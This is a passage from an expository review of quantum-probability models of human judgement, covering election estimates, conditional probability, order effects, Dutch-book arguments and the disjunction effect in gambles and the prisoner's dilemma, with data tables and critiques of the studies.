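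The belief then influences a response that moves along the scale from 0 to 100. The response starts from a spread of positions symmetric around 50. At each moment it may move up or down one point, and upward moves are more frequent when the believed probability is high. After a fixed time, the person reports the current position. Another parameter, b, can favour upward or downward moves regardless of the question.

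The exact predictions have no simple formula, but Huang and colleagues derive an approximation in which the mean response is a constant plus a multiple of the believed probability, much as in the classical models. If A is likelier than both B and "not B", the surplus roughly equals the constant. The constant comes from the response stage and would be there without quantum interference, so a positive surplus gives little support to the quantum part of the model.

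### Estimates of the 2020 election

Shortly before the 2020 American presidential election, Huang and colleagues recruited 1,451 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept 1,162 after quality checks. Each participant used a slider to answer 78 questions about whether Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states. Half the participants were asked about Ohio, Missouri and Michigan, and the rest about Georgia, Montana and Nevada. The questions covered single results, conjunctions, disjunctions and conditional probabilities. "Trump wins Ohio" served as the negation of "Biden wins Ohio".

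The addition law held approximately, but most of the other sums departed from their classical values, often by more than in the weather studies. The researchers did not expect binary complementarity to fail. Estimates for a statement and its negation added up to about 1.2 on average, with a similar excess for single results and more complex statements. Support theory, the noise model, the Bayesian sampler and the 2011 quantum model all require a total of 1. Minor candidates can't explain the excess, since their chances of winning could only lower the correct total for Biden and Trump.

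Huang and colleagues suggest that a Trump supporter might think Biden likely to win Michigan but still hesitate to give Trump a low probability there. The wording may also matter, because participants never saw an explicit negation such as "Biden does not win Michigan". In the quantum sequential sampler, the parameter b raises the total above 1. The probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to about 1 + 2b, so b = 0.1 gives a total of about 1.2.

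The data also weaken an earlier defence of the 2011 model. Its advocates had described double conjunction fallacies as rare, but here 37 per cent of all conjunctions received a higher estimate than both of their parts.

### What the quantum part contributes

Huang and colleagues compared the models with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures misfit and penalises extra parameters, so lower scores are better. They also removed all conjunctions or all disjunctions from the data, fitted the models to the rest, and measured how badly each model predicted the missing answers:

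| Model | BIC | Misfit on unseen conjunctions | Misfit on unseen disjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum sequential sampler | 616.5 | 183.8 | 209.6 |
| Same model without interference | 618.3 | 185.8 | 217.0 |
| Bayesian sampler | 662.9 | 231.2 | 204.7 |
| Random answers | 718.4 | – | – |

The quantum sequential sampler had the best BIC and predicted unseen conjunctions best, though the Bayesian sampler was slightly better on disjunctions. But the classical version of the sequential sampler had almost the same BIC as the quantum one. About 96 per cent of the improvement over the Bayesian sampler came from the new response stage and only 4 per cent from interference.

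Averages may hide differences between people. Adding interference significantly improved the fit for 576 of the 1,162 participants, far more than the 5 per cent expected by chance. Under a much stricter criterion, the improvement was still significant for 95 participants. The classical version, which leaves out interference, clearly did worse for these people, although another classical model might not. The classical version cannot give a conjunction a higher mean estimate than one of its parts, whereas the noise model can do so through Δd and the Bayesian sampler through a smaller sample.

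The comparison also put the Bayesian sampler at a disadvantage. Its prior is symmetric, so its estimates for a statement and its negation must sum to 1, while the parameter b allows the sequential sampler's estimates to sum to other values. The Bayesian sampler could also produce totals above 1 if its prior contained more imaginary instances of the event than of its negation. Huang and colleagues did not test such a version, so their result does not rule out a classical sampling model with a general upward bias.

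The sequential sampler had no such advantage on Zhu and colleagues' weather estimates, where binary complementarity roughly holds. The Bayesian sampler fitted slightly better overall, and the sequential sampler did better without interference than with it for three of the five pairs of weather conditions. Huang and colleagues suggest that people are familiar with combinations of weather and so treat them as compatible. They acknowledge that they are unsure of the reason, that deciding in advance which questions are incompatible remains a problem, and that their results do not settle whether quantum probabilities are necessary.

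### Cognitive reflection

The election study ended with the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that each have a tempting but wrong answer. People who solved more of them committed fewer conjunction and disjunction fallacies. Huang and colleagues interpret this as tentative support for their idea that careful thought is closer to classical probability and quick thought closer to quantum probability.

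In a follow-up, *Cognitive reflection and Normality Identities*, Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024) examined 16 sums that should equal 1 in classical probability. People with higher cognitive reflection scores violated these identities less. The quantum sequential sampler captured this trend best, although the researchers identified limitations of their model. The noise model and the Bayesian sampler could not easily account for either the average sums or their relation to the scores.

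Higher scores may also reflect more attention. Participants who took little care over 78 similar questions would probably do worse on the three problems and give less consistent estimates, whatever kind of probability they used. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of engagement apart from one easy attention check. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by asking each person the same questions twice and comparing the answers. Carelessness should make the answers vary between the two occasions, while interference should shift them in the same direction both times.

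## Estimates of conditional probability and the updating of beliefs

People's estimates for "A and B" and "A and not B" usually add up to more than their estimate for A. The conditional-probability rule divides P(A and B) by P(B), so it gives too large a number if people overestimate conjunctions relative to single events. Someone who estimates P(A given B) directly, without this division, could still answer sensibly.

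### Direct estimates and computed ratios

To find out whether people divide, Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, showed 45 Princeton students sets of 20 coloured triangles, squares and circles. Each set flashed up four times for one second, with the shapes in new positions each time, so that nobody could count them. The student then answered one question, such as how probable it was that a random shape was square, assuming it was red. The same set came back later with a different question, apparently without anyone noticing. A second experiment, with 45 other students, produced these averages:

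| True P(A given B) | Direct estimate | B | A and B | B and not A | P(A and B) / P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 1.15 |

The direct estimates were close to the truth, but the computed ratios were far too high, and one average exceeded 1. Averaging the ratios exaggerates the discrepancy, because a student who gives a very low estimate for B produces a very large ratio. Dividing the average estimates instead gives 0.59, 0.86 and 0.92, which are still above the direct estimates. Counting individual cases avoids this problem, and Zhao and colleagues found that the ratio exceeded the direct estimate in 82 per cent of them.

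A different ratio came closer. It replaces P(B) in the denominator with P(A and B) + P(B and not A), which equals P(B) by the law of total probability. Because of the surplus, this sum is larger than people's estimate of P(B). The new ratios average 0.45, 0.71 and 0.86.

The pattern also holds for events that nobody can count. Zhao and colleagues asked 557 people online about pairs of future events, such as humans walking on Mars by 2050 and NASA merging with the European Space Agency by 2030. Each person estimated only one probability per pair. Direct conditional estimates averaged 0.45, compared with 0.91 for the standard ratio and 0.50 for the ratio with the sum in its denominator.

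These results do not show that people calculate the better-fitting ratio. A student might instead picture the red shapes and judge how many are squares. Zhao and colleagues object that their ratio predicted the direct estimates better than the true proportions did. But it did so in only 60 per cent of cases, and a student who pictured the shapes slightly wrongly would also miss the true proportion.

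The quantum model defines P(A given B) as P(B, then A) divided by P(B), so the ratio rule holds for anyone who considers B first when judging the conjunction. The model can therefore explain the high ratios only if people consider A first and the two questions are incompatible. Incompatibility seems unlikely for the colour and shape of a figure on a screen.

### Conditional estimates with random errors

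Costello and Watts (2016), in *A model of conditional probability judgment*, extend their noise model to estimates of conditional probability. In this model, a person recalls instances that they read as B and estimates P(A|B) as the share they also read as A. Each reading has the same small chance d of being wrong. The mean estimate is therefore the probability of reading an instance as both A and B, divided by the probability of reading it as B.

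For the office workers, with d at 0.1, the probability of reading someone as both a cyclist and a city dweller is 0.282, and as a city dweller 0.58. Dividing the first by the second gives a mean estimate of 0.49 for "cycles given lives in the city", close to the true 0.50. For a question about the conjunction, the model instead treats "cycles and lives in the city" as a single label with a single chance of error, which gives a mean estimate of 0.34. Dividing that by 0.58 gives 0.59. The model therefore predicts that the computed ratio will be too high even though the person's reasoning follows classical probability.

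Costello and Watts tested the model on 60 Dublin students, who estimated ten probabilities for each of five pairs of Irish weather conditions. Half the students saw one set of pairs and half saw another. All the quantities below are zero in classical probability:

| Quantity | Predicted mean | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A given B) × P(B) − P(B given A) × P(A) | 0 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
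| P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)) − P(A) | 0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| P(A and B) − P(A given B) × P(B) | About d/2 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) | d | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The second and fourth rows both express the law of total probability. The same students obeyed it when the calculation used conditional probabilities but violated it when it used conjunctions. This suggests that the violations come from how people estimate conjunctions, not from how they relate A to B.

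In the quantum account, if the questions were incompatible, the first row would measure an order effect and the second an interference term with its sign reversed. The results showed neither, but a quantum modeller can reply that weather conditions are familiar to people, so questions about them are compatible.

The near-zero averages are weaker evidence of good conditional reasoning than they look, because someone who ignored the condition and gave P(A) when asked for P(A given B) would also score exactly zero in the first two rows. The prediction of d/2 is only a midpoint, which holds if exactly one of the two conditions occurs on half of all days. The model also fits the coloured-shape results poorly. When the true share of "A and B" was 0.4, students put it at about 0.5 on average. Random misreading pulls estimates towards one half, but it would pull them all the way only if people were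 guessing.

Unlike the noise model, the Bayesian sampler of Zhu and colleagues assumes that a person imagines only instances of B, so no errors about B enter the estimate. The person then adjusts the share of those instances that are also A towards one half. For the office workers, a comparable adjustment gives 0.50 for "cycles given lives in the city" and 0.70 for the reverse, compared with 0.49 and 0.67 in the noise model. Differences this small are hard to detect for any one pair of events.

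### Base rates and inverted probabilities

The students who judged shapes rarely confused P(A given B) with P(B given A). This mistake, known as the inverse fallacy, is more common in word problems that require Bayes' theorem. A related error is base-rate neglect, in which people ignore how common something was before the new evidence arrived.

Kahneman and Tversky's taxicab problem of 1972 shows base-rate neglect. In a city where 85 per cent of the cabs are green and 15 per cent are blue, a witness says that a blue cab caused an accident. The witness identifies colours correctly 80 per cent of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the cab was blue is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17), or 0.41, but the usual answer is 0.80.

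People could reach that answer, 0.80, by ignoring the base rate and treating the two colours as equally common, or by inverting the conditional and reporting how often the witness says "blue" when a cab is blue. The two errors give different answers in a medical problem that David Eddy described in 1982. Suppose 1 per cent of the women in a group have breast cancer, and an X-ray is positive for 80 per cent of women with cancer and 10 per cent of those without. The probability of cancer after a positive result is about 7.5 per cent. Ignoring the base rate would give 89 per cent, and inverting the conditional would give 80 per cent. Most of the doctors Eddy asked about a problem of this kind said about 75 per cent, which is closer to the answer from inversion.

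A quantum model that represents each answer by a one-dimensional subspace predicts the inverse fallacy, because of reciprocity. But it predicts that the two conditional probabilities are equal for every pair of questions, and the evidence is less uniform. Trueblood, Yearsley and Pothos (2017), in *A Quantum Probability Framework for Human Probabilistic Inference*, mention a proposal by Krynski and Tenenbaum that people commit the fallacy only when the two probabilities are roughly equal. This proposal is hard to reconcile with Eddy's doctors, who committed the fallacy when the two probabilities were far apart.

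### When the order of evidence matters

Suppose a juror thinks guilt and innocence equally likely. A fingerprint is four times as probable if the defendant is guilty, and an alibi is half as probable. The fingerprint raises the odds of guilt to 4 to 1, and the alibi then lowers them to 2 to 1. If the alibi comes first, the odds fall to 1 to 2 and then rise to 2 to 1. Bayes' theorem gives the same final belief in either order because "fingerprint and alibi" is the same event as "alibi and fingerprint".

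People often reach different beliefs when they receive the same evidence in a different order. In *What Is Rational and Irrational in Human Decision Making*, Pothos, Waddup and colleagues (2021) cite such order effects among medical professionals making diagnoses and participants in mock trials, and argue that carelessness is unlikely to explain them.

In *A Quantum Probability Account of Order Effects in Inference* (2011), Jennifer Trueblood and Jerome Busemeyer proposed that people treat such pieces of evidence as incompatible. They applied this quantum model to a medical task and a jury task, and compared it with Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, in which people raise or lower their current belief as each piece of evidence arrives.

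Belief adjustment can produce an order effect with ordinary numbers. Suppose the fingerprint closes 40 per cent of the gap between the juror's current belief and certainty of guilt, and the alibi reduces the current belief by 40 per cent. Starting from 0.5, the fingerprint raises the belief to 0.7 and the alibi then lowers it to 0.42. In the other order, the belief falls to 0.3 and then rises to 0.58. The later evidence has more influence, which is called a recency effect.

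Both the quantum model and an additive belief-adjustment model fitted Trueblood and Busemeyer's jury data well. Their later experiment with extreme evidence favoured the quantum model. That result counts against the additive adjustment rule, but not against every classical model in which the state changes.

A Bayesian can also treat order as evidence. If lawyers tend to save their best argument for last, a juror has reason to give the last argument more weight. Trueblood and colleagues accept that a Bayesian model with an extra variable for order can reproduce any order effect, but object that it only redescribes the data unless it specifies in advance how order changes the probabilities.

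### Three experiments on causes and effects

Trueblood and colleagues tested several predictions of the quantum approach with invented animals. In one version, students learned about a shrimp that could have a high or low amount of a neurotransmitter, a fast or normal sleep cycle, and a high or low body weight. A high amount of the neurotransmitter (X) and a fast sleep cycle (Y) each caused high weight (E). Most shrimp had X, few had Y, and half had E. The researchers looked for five phenomena:

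- **Order effects:** the judgement of E depends on whether the person learns about X or Y first.
- **Reciprocity:** P(X given Y) equals P(Y given X), or the same holds for a cause and the effect.
- **Memorylessness:** only the latest information counts, so learning Y and then X has the same result as learning X alone.
- **Violations of the Markov condition:** the presence of one cause changes the estimate for the other, although the causal diagram makes them independent.
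- **Anti-discounting:** when E is present, learning that X is present raises the estimate for Y, although X already explains E.

A classical distribution can also produce the last two if X and Y are correlated, so they are not distinctively quantum. The researchers told the students that biologists knew of no relationship between the two causes, but this does not rule one out.

In the first experiment, 58 students chose between high weight, low weight and "equally likely", which scored 1, 0 and 0.5. When the shrimp had X but not Y, the average score was 0.42 if students learned about X first and 0.68 if they learned about it last. When it had Y but not X, the average score was 0.63 if they learned about X first and 0.37 if they learned about it last. In both cases, the later information had more influence. Both pieces of information stayed on the screen, so forgetting cannot explain the difference.

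The procedure may have encouraged recency, because students gave a judgement after each of the two pieces of information. In earlier studies of causal learning, Dennis and Ahn found that early information had more weight, while Collins and Shanks found recency when participants gave judgements along the way.

The evidence for reciprocity was weak to moderate. Memorylessness failed clearly when the two causes pointed in different directions. Trueblood and colleagues then compared models that differ in which questions they treat as compatible. A lower score means a better balance of fit and simplicity, and a gap of ten is usually considered strong evidence:

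| Model | Compatible questions | Dimensions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible causes | X with Y | 4 | −42.55 |
| Noisy quantum | None | 2 | −38.95 |
| Classical | All | 8 | −25.32 |
| Simple quantum | None | 2 | −25.20 |
| Incompatible causes | Each cause with E | 4 | −4.03 |

The noisy quantum model replaces projection with another quantum instrument, which has an error rate of about 3 per cent, so the model does not have to satisfy reciprocity and memorylessness exactly. The best-scoring model treats X and Y as compatible, so it cannot produce the order effects between them, which were the clearest non-classical result. Its advantage over the classical model must come from other questions.

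The second experiment left out order effects and asked another 58 students for numerical estimates. These very clearly violated the Markov condition and gave moderate evidence for reciprocity. The classical model fitted 23 students best, the quantum model with compatible causes fitted 20 best, and the noisy quantum model fitted 15 best, so some form of quantum model was best for a majority.

Students who came close to reciprocity also tended to come close to memorylessness, as the two-dimensional model predicts. But both measures average the absolute differences between pairs of answers, and careless answering makes those differences larger, so the same correlation would appear if some students answered less carefully than others. Trueblood and colleagues adjusted for how much of the scale each student used, but not for inconsistency, which they could have estimated because every student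 answered each question twice.

### More classical with practice

In the third experiment, 60 students answered similar questions in six blocks and then took the Cognitive Reflection Test. This time they learned exact base rates: 90 per cent of the animals had X, 10 per cent had Y and 50 per cent had E. Overall, the results provided strong evidence against reciprocity and memorylessness, perhaps because of these figures.

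Order effects became smaller with practice and were smallest among the students with the highest test scores. Among the 20 students who solved none of the test problems, the noisy quantum model initially fit the judgements much better than the classical model, but the two fit about equally well by the end. The middle group showed no such change, and the noisy quantum model still fit its judgements best in the last blocks. In the highest-scoring group, the classical model and the model with compatible causes fit best from the start. The evidence that judgements become more classical therefore comes mainly from the 20 students who solved none of the problems.

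Trueblood and colleagues suggest that the experiment accidentally taught these students how X and Y were related. At first, the students may have assumed that the two features usually occur together, since both raise weight. With base rates of 90 and 10 per cent, at most 20 per cent of shrimp can have both features or neither, so no classical probability table fits the beliefs of someone who thinks the figure is 70 per cent. The questions repeatedly described shrimp with only one of the features, which could have corrected the assumption.

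This explanation is plausible, but it does not need quantum theory. A person can begin with an impossible guess about a correlation and then revise it without any change from subspaces to sets. The students may also have remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which would shrink order effects however they first reasoned.

### A sure loss from a conditional bet

A departure from the classical rules is not irrational just because it is a departure. The Dutch-book argument offers a standard: people should not set prices for bets that guarantee them a loss. Suppose someone will buy or sell any bet on a randomly chosen office worker at these prices:

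- £60 for a bet that pays £100 if the worker lives in the city.
- £30 for a bet that pays £100 if the worker lives in the city and cycles.
- £60 for a bet that pays £100 if the worker cycles, with a refund if the worker does not live in the city.

By the conditional-probability rule, the third bet should cost £50, since 0.30 / 0.60 is 0.50. A bookmaker sells the person this conditional bet, buys the £30 bet from them, and sells them a smaller version of the first bet, which costs £36 and pays £60. The person's gains and losses are:

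| | City, cycles | City, does not cycle | Lives elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the conditional bet | +40 | −60 | 0 |
| Sells the bet on "city and cycles" | −70 | +30 | +30 |
| Buys the smaller bet on "city" | +24 | +24 | −36 |
| Total | −6 | −6 | −6 |

The person loses £6 whatever happens. If the conditional price were below £50, the bookmaker would reverse all three trades. Only a price of £50 avoids a certain loss.

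A similar argument applies to updating. Suppose the person prices the conditional bet correctly at £50, but will value it at £60 after learning that the worker lives in the city. A bookmaker who knows this buys the bet for £50 and sells it back for £60 if the worker turns out to live there. The bookmaker also sells the person, for £6, a bet that pays £10 if the worker lives in the city. The person again loses £6 in every case. Order effects also expose the person to a sure loss if the bookmaker knows which evidence will come first, because one advance price cannot match two different final beliefs. A person who considers the order informative and sets a separate advance price for each order avoids this loss.

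These arguments assume that the person accepts every bet at the stated price and values each pound equally, and that "lives in the city" is the same event in every bet.

### Do quantum probabilities avoid a sure loss?

Pothos, Busemeyer and colleagues (2017) argue in *The rational status of quantum cognition* that quantum probabilities protect people from Dutch books just as classical ones do. This is true if the questions are always asked in the same order, because the probabilities of the answers then form an ordinary joint probability table that obeys every classical rule.

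The difficulty arises when bets involve more than one context. In the earlier two-question example, yes to B has a probability of 0.70 when B comes first. When A comes first, the probability is 0.479 for "A yes, B yes" and 0.021 for "A no, B yes". If a person prices bets at these probabilities, a bookmaker can sell them a £100 bet on yes to B for £70 and buy from them £100 bets on the two combinations for £50 in total. If B has the same answer in every bet, the payouts cancel and the person is certain to lose £20.

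The person avoids a guaranteed loss only if "B on its own" and "B after A" are different events, so that one can be true when the other is false. Pothos and colleagues make this assumption explicit by giving "bank teller" one label when it appears alone and another when it appears with "feminist". Linda could then be a bank teller in one sense but not in the other, so the conjunction fallacy no longer guarantees a loss.

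Classical probability gives the same protection against a Dutch book once the events have separate labels, as they acknowledge. They prefer quantum theory because it relates the probabilities in different contexts. That may make it a better description of people's judgements, but the relation is not needed to avoid a Dutch book, since two unrelated classical probability tables would be equally safe from one.

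Pothos and colleagues tested whether people give "bank teller" different meanings. In an online study with 1,838 participants, some estimated how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers without seeing the conjunction. Others answered the same question alongside questions about "feminist" and "feminist and bank teller". The typical estimate was about 9 in the first group and about 11 in the second, a small but statistically significant difference. This does not show that the meaning changed, because a nearby question can influence an estimate without altering what the words refer to. The researchers regard the result as only suggestive.

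They also concede that believing two events are different may itself be irrational. For example, a Scandinavian either has blue eyes or does not, whether or not anyone also asks about hair colour. In their 2021 review, Pothos and colleagues limit the protection to people who bet on only some of the possible events, and conclude that the usual judgement about Linda is still irrational.

They illustrate a case where the protection makes sense with a baby whose parents check at ten o'clock and again at eleven whether she is asleep on her back. The first check disturbs her and she rolls over, so her position at eleven depends on whether anyone looked at ten. Different prices for the two situations are then reasonable. A poll answer can likewise depend on an earlier question, but the colour of a cab that has already caused an accident cannot depend on the order in which a juror thinks about the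 evidence.

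## Choices made with and without knowing an outcome

People can accept or decline a bet without putting a number on a belief, so studies of choices avoid doubts about how people use a probability scale. Experimenters compare how often people accept a bet when they know the result of an earlier event with how often they accept when they do not know it. The comparison is based on a rule about preferences that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. The rule resembles the law of total probability, and several authors have treated it as a consequence of that law.

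### The sure-thing principle

According to Savage's sure-thing principle, a person who would choose an action after learning that an event had happened, and also after learning that it had not, should choose it without knowing. Savage imagined a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Republican candidate would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrat would win, so he has no reason to wait for the result.

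In expected-utility theory, the advantage of buying the property without knowing the election result is a weighted average of its advantages under each result. If both are positive, so is the average. This assumes that buying the property does not affect the election.

A group's acceptance rate without information can fall outside the range between its rates after a win and after a loss, even if everyone obeys the sure-thing principle. The law of total probability also involves a weighted average, but the analogy fails because an acceptance rate doesn't measure the advantage of betting. In the population described earlier, half the people bet again only after news of a win, half only after news of a loss, and nobody without news. Expected-utility theory allows this if each person would lose more by betting after the wrong result than they would gain by betting after the right one.

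### The repeated gamble

Tversky and Shafir tested the principle in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992). They asked 98 people to imagine that they had just played a game with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and offered them the same bet again. When they were told they had won the first bet, 69 per cent accepted the second. A week later they were told they had lost, and 59 per cent accepted. Ten days after that, they were told they would not know the result until they had decided, and 36 per cent accepted.

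Tversky and Shafir called this drop the disjunction effect because the uninformed participants knew only the disjunction "won or lost". Order does not explain the drop, even though the version without a result always came last. When three separate groups of 71 people each saw only one version, they accepted at rates of 69, 57 and 38 per cent. Pothos and Busemeyer described the stakes as real in *A quantum probability explanation for violations of 'rational' decision theory* (2009), but Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos note in *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles* (2020) that no real money was at risk.

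Of the 98 people, 40 accepted both after a win and after a loss, and 26 of these declined when they did not know the outcome. Another four declined both after a win and after a loss but accepted when they did not know. If the answers expressed settled preferences, these 30 people violated the sure-thing principle.

The other answers cast doubt on whether people had settled preferences. Each of the eight possible combinations of three answers occurred about as often as it would if everyone had answered the three versions independently, with chances of accepting of 69, 59 and 36 per cent. For example, "accept, accept, decline" would be expected 26 per cent of the time, and its observed share was 27 per cent. Someone with a 64 per cent chance of accepting every time, whatever they knew, would produce this combination 15 per cent of the time. Broekaert and colleagues therefore treat each answer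 as a random draw from an underlying tendency. Such inconsistency can explain some of the 26 cases, but it does not explain why the tendency to accept fell by almost half.

### Attempts to repeat the gamble result

In 2001 Kühberger, Komunska and Perner repeated the gamble in Austria and found no significant disjunction effect. They offered the original stakes and smaller ones to separate groups, and smaller stakes to 35 people who answered every version. They also ran a real-money version, in which they led students to believe they were risking their own cash, then cancelled the debts.

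Lambdin and Burdsal argued in 2007 that only people who accept after both a win and a loss can show the effect, so the analysis should leave out everyone else. By that measure, 26 of 40 people violated the principle in the 1992 study, compared with 3 of 13 in the Austrian study and 9 of 21 in Lambdin and Burdsal's experiment, which had 55 participants. Broekaert and colleagues reject this analysis because it treats three random draws as one reasoned plan.

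Their own experiments used American participants recruited online and imaginary stakes from $50 against $25 up to $400 against $200. In the larger one, 1,119 people gave complete answers and 822 passed the attention checks. Half of these saw all the bets with known results first, and the others started with the unknown results. The individual answers that Broekaert and colleagues tabulate give these acceptance rates, in per cent, with their own figures taken at the original stakes:

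| Same people in every version | Participants | After a win | After a loss | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir | 98 | 69 | 59 | 36 |
| Kühberger, Komunska and Perner | 35 | 80 | 37 | 43 |
| Lambdin and Burdsal | 55 | 64 | 47 | 38 |
| Broekaert and colleagues, random order | 94 | 45 | 66 | 60 |
| Broekaert and colleagues, known results first | 407 | 60 | 73 | 67 |
| Broekaert and colleagues, unknown results first | 415 | 58 | 65 | 70 |

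Only Lambdin and Burdsal's rates repeat the original pattern, with a much smaller drop. In Broekaert and colleagues' study, people who started with unknown results accepted more often when they didn't know the result than when they did. This is the opposite of the disjunction effect, and the difference was clearly significant across all stakes. Broekaert and colleagues also separately analysed the 429 people who had turned down at least one one-stage bet. Those in this group who saw known results first showed a small disjunction effect, but its significance depended on how the test handled ties (p = 0.045 or 0.062).

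Ziano and colleagues ran a close replication with 890 online participants in 2021. FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The effect size, measured by Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1, fell from 0.26 in the original to 0.11 for the gamble, with an interval that included zero. It rose from 0.22 to 0.30 for the Hawaiian holiday, where people could also pay a small fee to decide after the exam result.

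### The prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. *A Resource-Rational Mechanistic Approach to One-shot Non-cooperative Games* (Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues, 2019) takes an example from Shafir and Tversky's 1992 study. Each player receives 75 if both cooperate and 30 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 85 and the other player 25. Each player therefore receives more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both receive more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

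Shafir and Tversky had the same people play some games knowing the other player's choice and others without knowing it. The participants defected in 97 per cent of games when they knew the other player had defected, in 84 per cent when they knew the other player had cooperated, and in 63 per cent when they did not know.

Group rates like these can reveal violations of the sure-thing principle, though by a different test from the one most authors use. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens derive what they call the disjunction law. If 3 per cent of choices are to cooperate with a known defector and 16 per cent are to cooperate with a known cooperator, at most 19 per cent can involve cooperation in either case. At least 81 per cent must then involve defecting in both, and the sure-thing principle requires defection in all of these when the other player's choice is unknown. In general:

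unknown rate ≥ rate for one outcome + rate for the other − 100 per cent

The same argument applied to cooperation shows that the unknown rate can't exceed the sum of the two known rates. Rates that satisfy both conditions could always come from a population in which everyone obeys the principle, so no stricter test of group rates is possible.

Pothos and Busemeyer's 2009 paper lists three later studies of the game. The last column applies the disjunction law to their figures:

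| Percentage who defect | Other defects | Other cooperates | Unknown | Minimum for unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 97 | 84 | 63 | 81 |
| Croson, 1999 | 67 | 32 | 30 | 0 |
| Li and Taplin, 2002 | 83 | 66 | 60 | 49 |
| Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang, 2006 | 91 | 84 | 66 | 75 |

Two studies fall short of the minimum, by 18 and 9 percentage points, though sampling error could account for part of the smaller gap. The original gamble satisfies the law, because the rate with the outcome unknown was 36%, 8 points above the minimum of 28% (69 + 59 − 100). The prisoner's-dilemma effect is therefore better supported than the gamble effect, because the drop recurs in other studies and in two of them is large enough to imply that some choices violated the sure-thing principle. Croson's study adds little support, since the rate fell only two points below the lower of the two known-outcome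 rates. Croson also used a different design, asking players to guess the other player's choice instead of revealing it.

### The quantum model and its Markov rival

Pothos and Busemeyer built their 2009 model for the prisoner's dilemma and then applied it to the gamble. The model has four axes, one for each combination of what the player believes the opponent will do and what the player intends to do. An uninformed player starts with an amplitude of ½ on each axis. Learning that the opponent has defected sets the amplitudes on the two axes where the opponent cooperates to zero and rescales the other two.

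The state then changes while the player thinks, following Schrödinger's equation, which describes how quantum states change over time. One process moves the state towards whichever action has the higher payoff, with a strength set by the parameter μ. Another, with strength γ, makes belief and intention agree, so that a player who leans towards cooperating comes to expect cooperation. Pothos and Busemeyer base this second process on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with one's actions. Shafir and Tversky had called it wishful thinking.

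Because the equation is linear, the uninformed player's final state is the sum of the two informed players' final states, divided by √2. The probability of defecting is therefore:

P(defect, unknown) = ½ P(defect, opponent defects) + ½ P(defect, opponent cooperates) + interference term

If payoffs alone drove the change, the interference term would be zero, because the parts of the state in which the opponent defects and cooperates would never mix. In the model, wishful thinking mixes them. With μ = 0.51 and γ = 2.09, the model gives defection rates of 81 per cent when the opponent is known to defect and 65 per cent when the opponent is known to cooperate. Interference of −16 points lowers the average of these rates from 73 per cent to 57 per cent, the predicted rate when the opponent's choice is unknown. The corresponding observed averages over the four studies are 84, 66 and 55 per cent.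 For the gamble, other parameter values give rates of playing again of 68 per cent after a known win, 58 per cent after a known loss and 37 per cent when the outcome is unknown.

In this model, belief and action at any one moment are compatible questions. Pothos and Busemeyer considered making them incompatible, with one-dimensional answers, but reciprocity would then have required people to defect against a known cooperator at the same rate as they cooperated with a known defector. The rates measured in 1992 were 84 and 3 per cent. Because the questions are compatible, the four combinations of belief and action span the space, and the distributive law holds for belief and action at the moment of choice. The law fails only between the belief before the player starts thinking and the action afterwards, because their projections do not commute.

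The rival Markov model has the same four combinations and the same two psychological processes, but describes them with ordinary probabilities. It treats the uninformed player as a mixture of the two informed players, and each part of the mixture changes as it would alone. The predicted defection rate for uninformed players must therefore lie between the rates for the two informed players, whatever the payoffs, the strength of wishful thinking or the time of the decision. Pothos and Busemeyer prove that this remains true even if wishful thinking occurs only in uninformed players, because in their Markov model it changes beliefs but not the overall rate of defection.

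The proof excludes a large class of classical models, but only those in which not knowing the outcome is a mixture of knowing one outcome and knowing the other. A model in which uninformed people follow a different procedure from informed people is not subject to the bound. Broekaert and colleagues acknowledge that a Markov model could reproduce the effect if it added noise between the final state and the response.

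The quantum model's close fit is not strong evidence either, because the model uses two adjustable parameters to match three averages. Its choice probabilities also rise and fall in cycles over time, so Pothos and Busemeyer assume that people decide near the first peak, after roughly two seconds. Allowing the decision time to vary gives similar rates, but studies of the disjunction effect have not measured decision times.

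In a more demanding comparison, Broekaert and colleagues fitted quantum, Markov and logistic models, with nine parameters each, to their gamble data. The misfit scores were 42, 124 and 123 respectively (lower is better), and they concluded that some of the data require quantum principles. But nearly two thirds of the quantum model's advantage over the Markov model came from the people who had accepted every simple bet. This group showed no significant violation of the classical bound, so much of the advantage must come from something else, such as how acceptance varied with the stakes.

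### Reasons and random samples

Tversky and Shafir's own explanation was that people look for a reason to choose. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* suggests that people can have a good reason to play again whether they won or lost, but that the reason differs. After a win they can afford to play again, and after a loss they have a chance to recover the money. When they don't know the result, neither reason clearly applies, and they are reluctant to think through both possibilities.

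They made the idea precise for the gamble with prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and losses count for more. As a simplified example, suppose a gain of x dollars is worth √x and a loss of x dollars is worth −2√x:

| | Value of stopping | Average value of playing again | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won $200 | 14.1 | 15.0 | Accept |
| Lost $100 | −20.0 | −9.1 | Accept |
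| Result unknown, first bet ignored | 0 | −2.9 | Decline |

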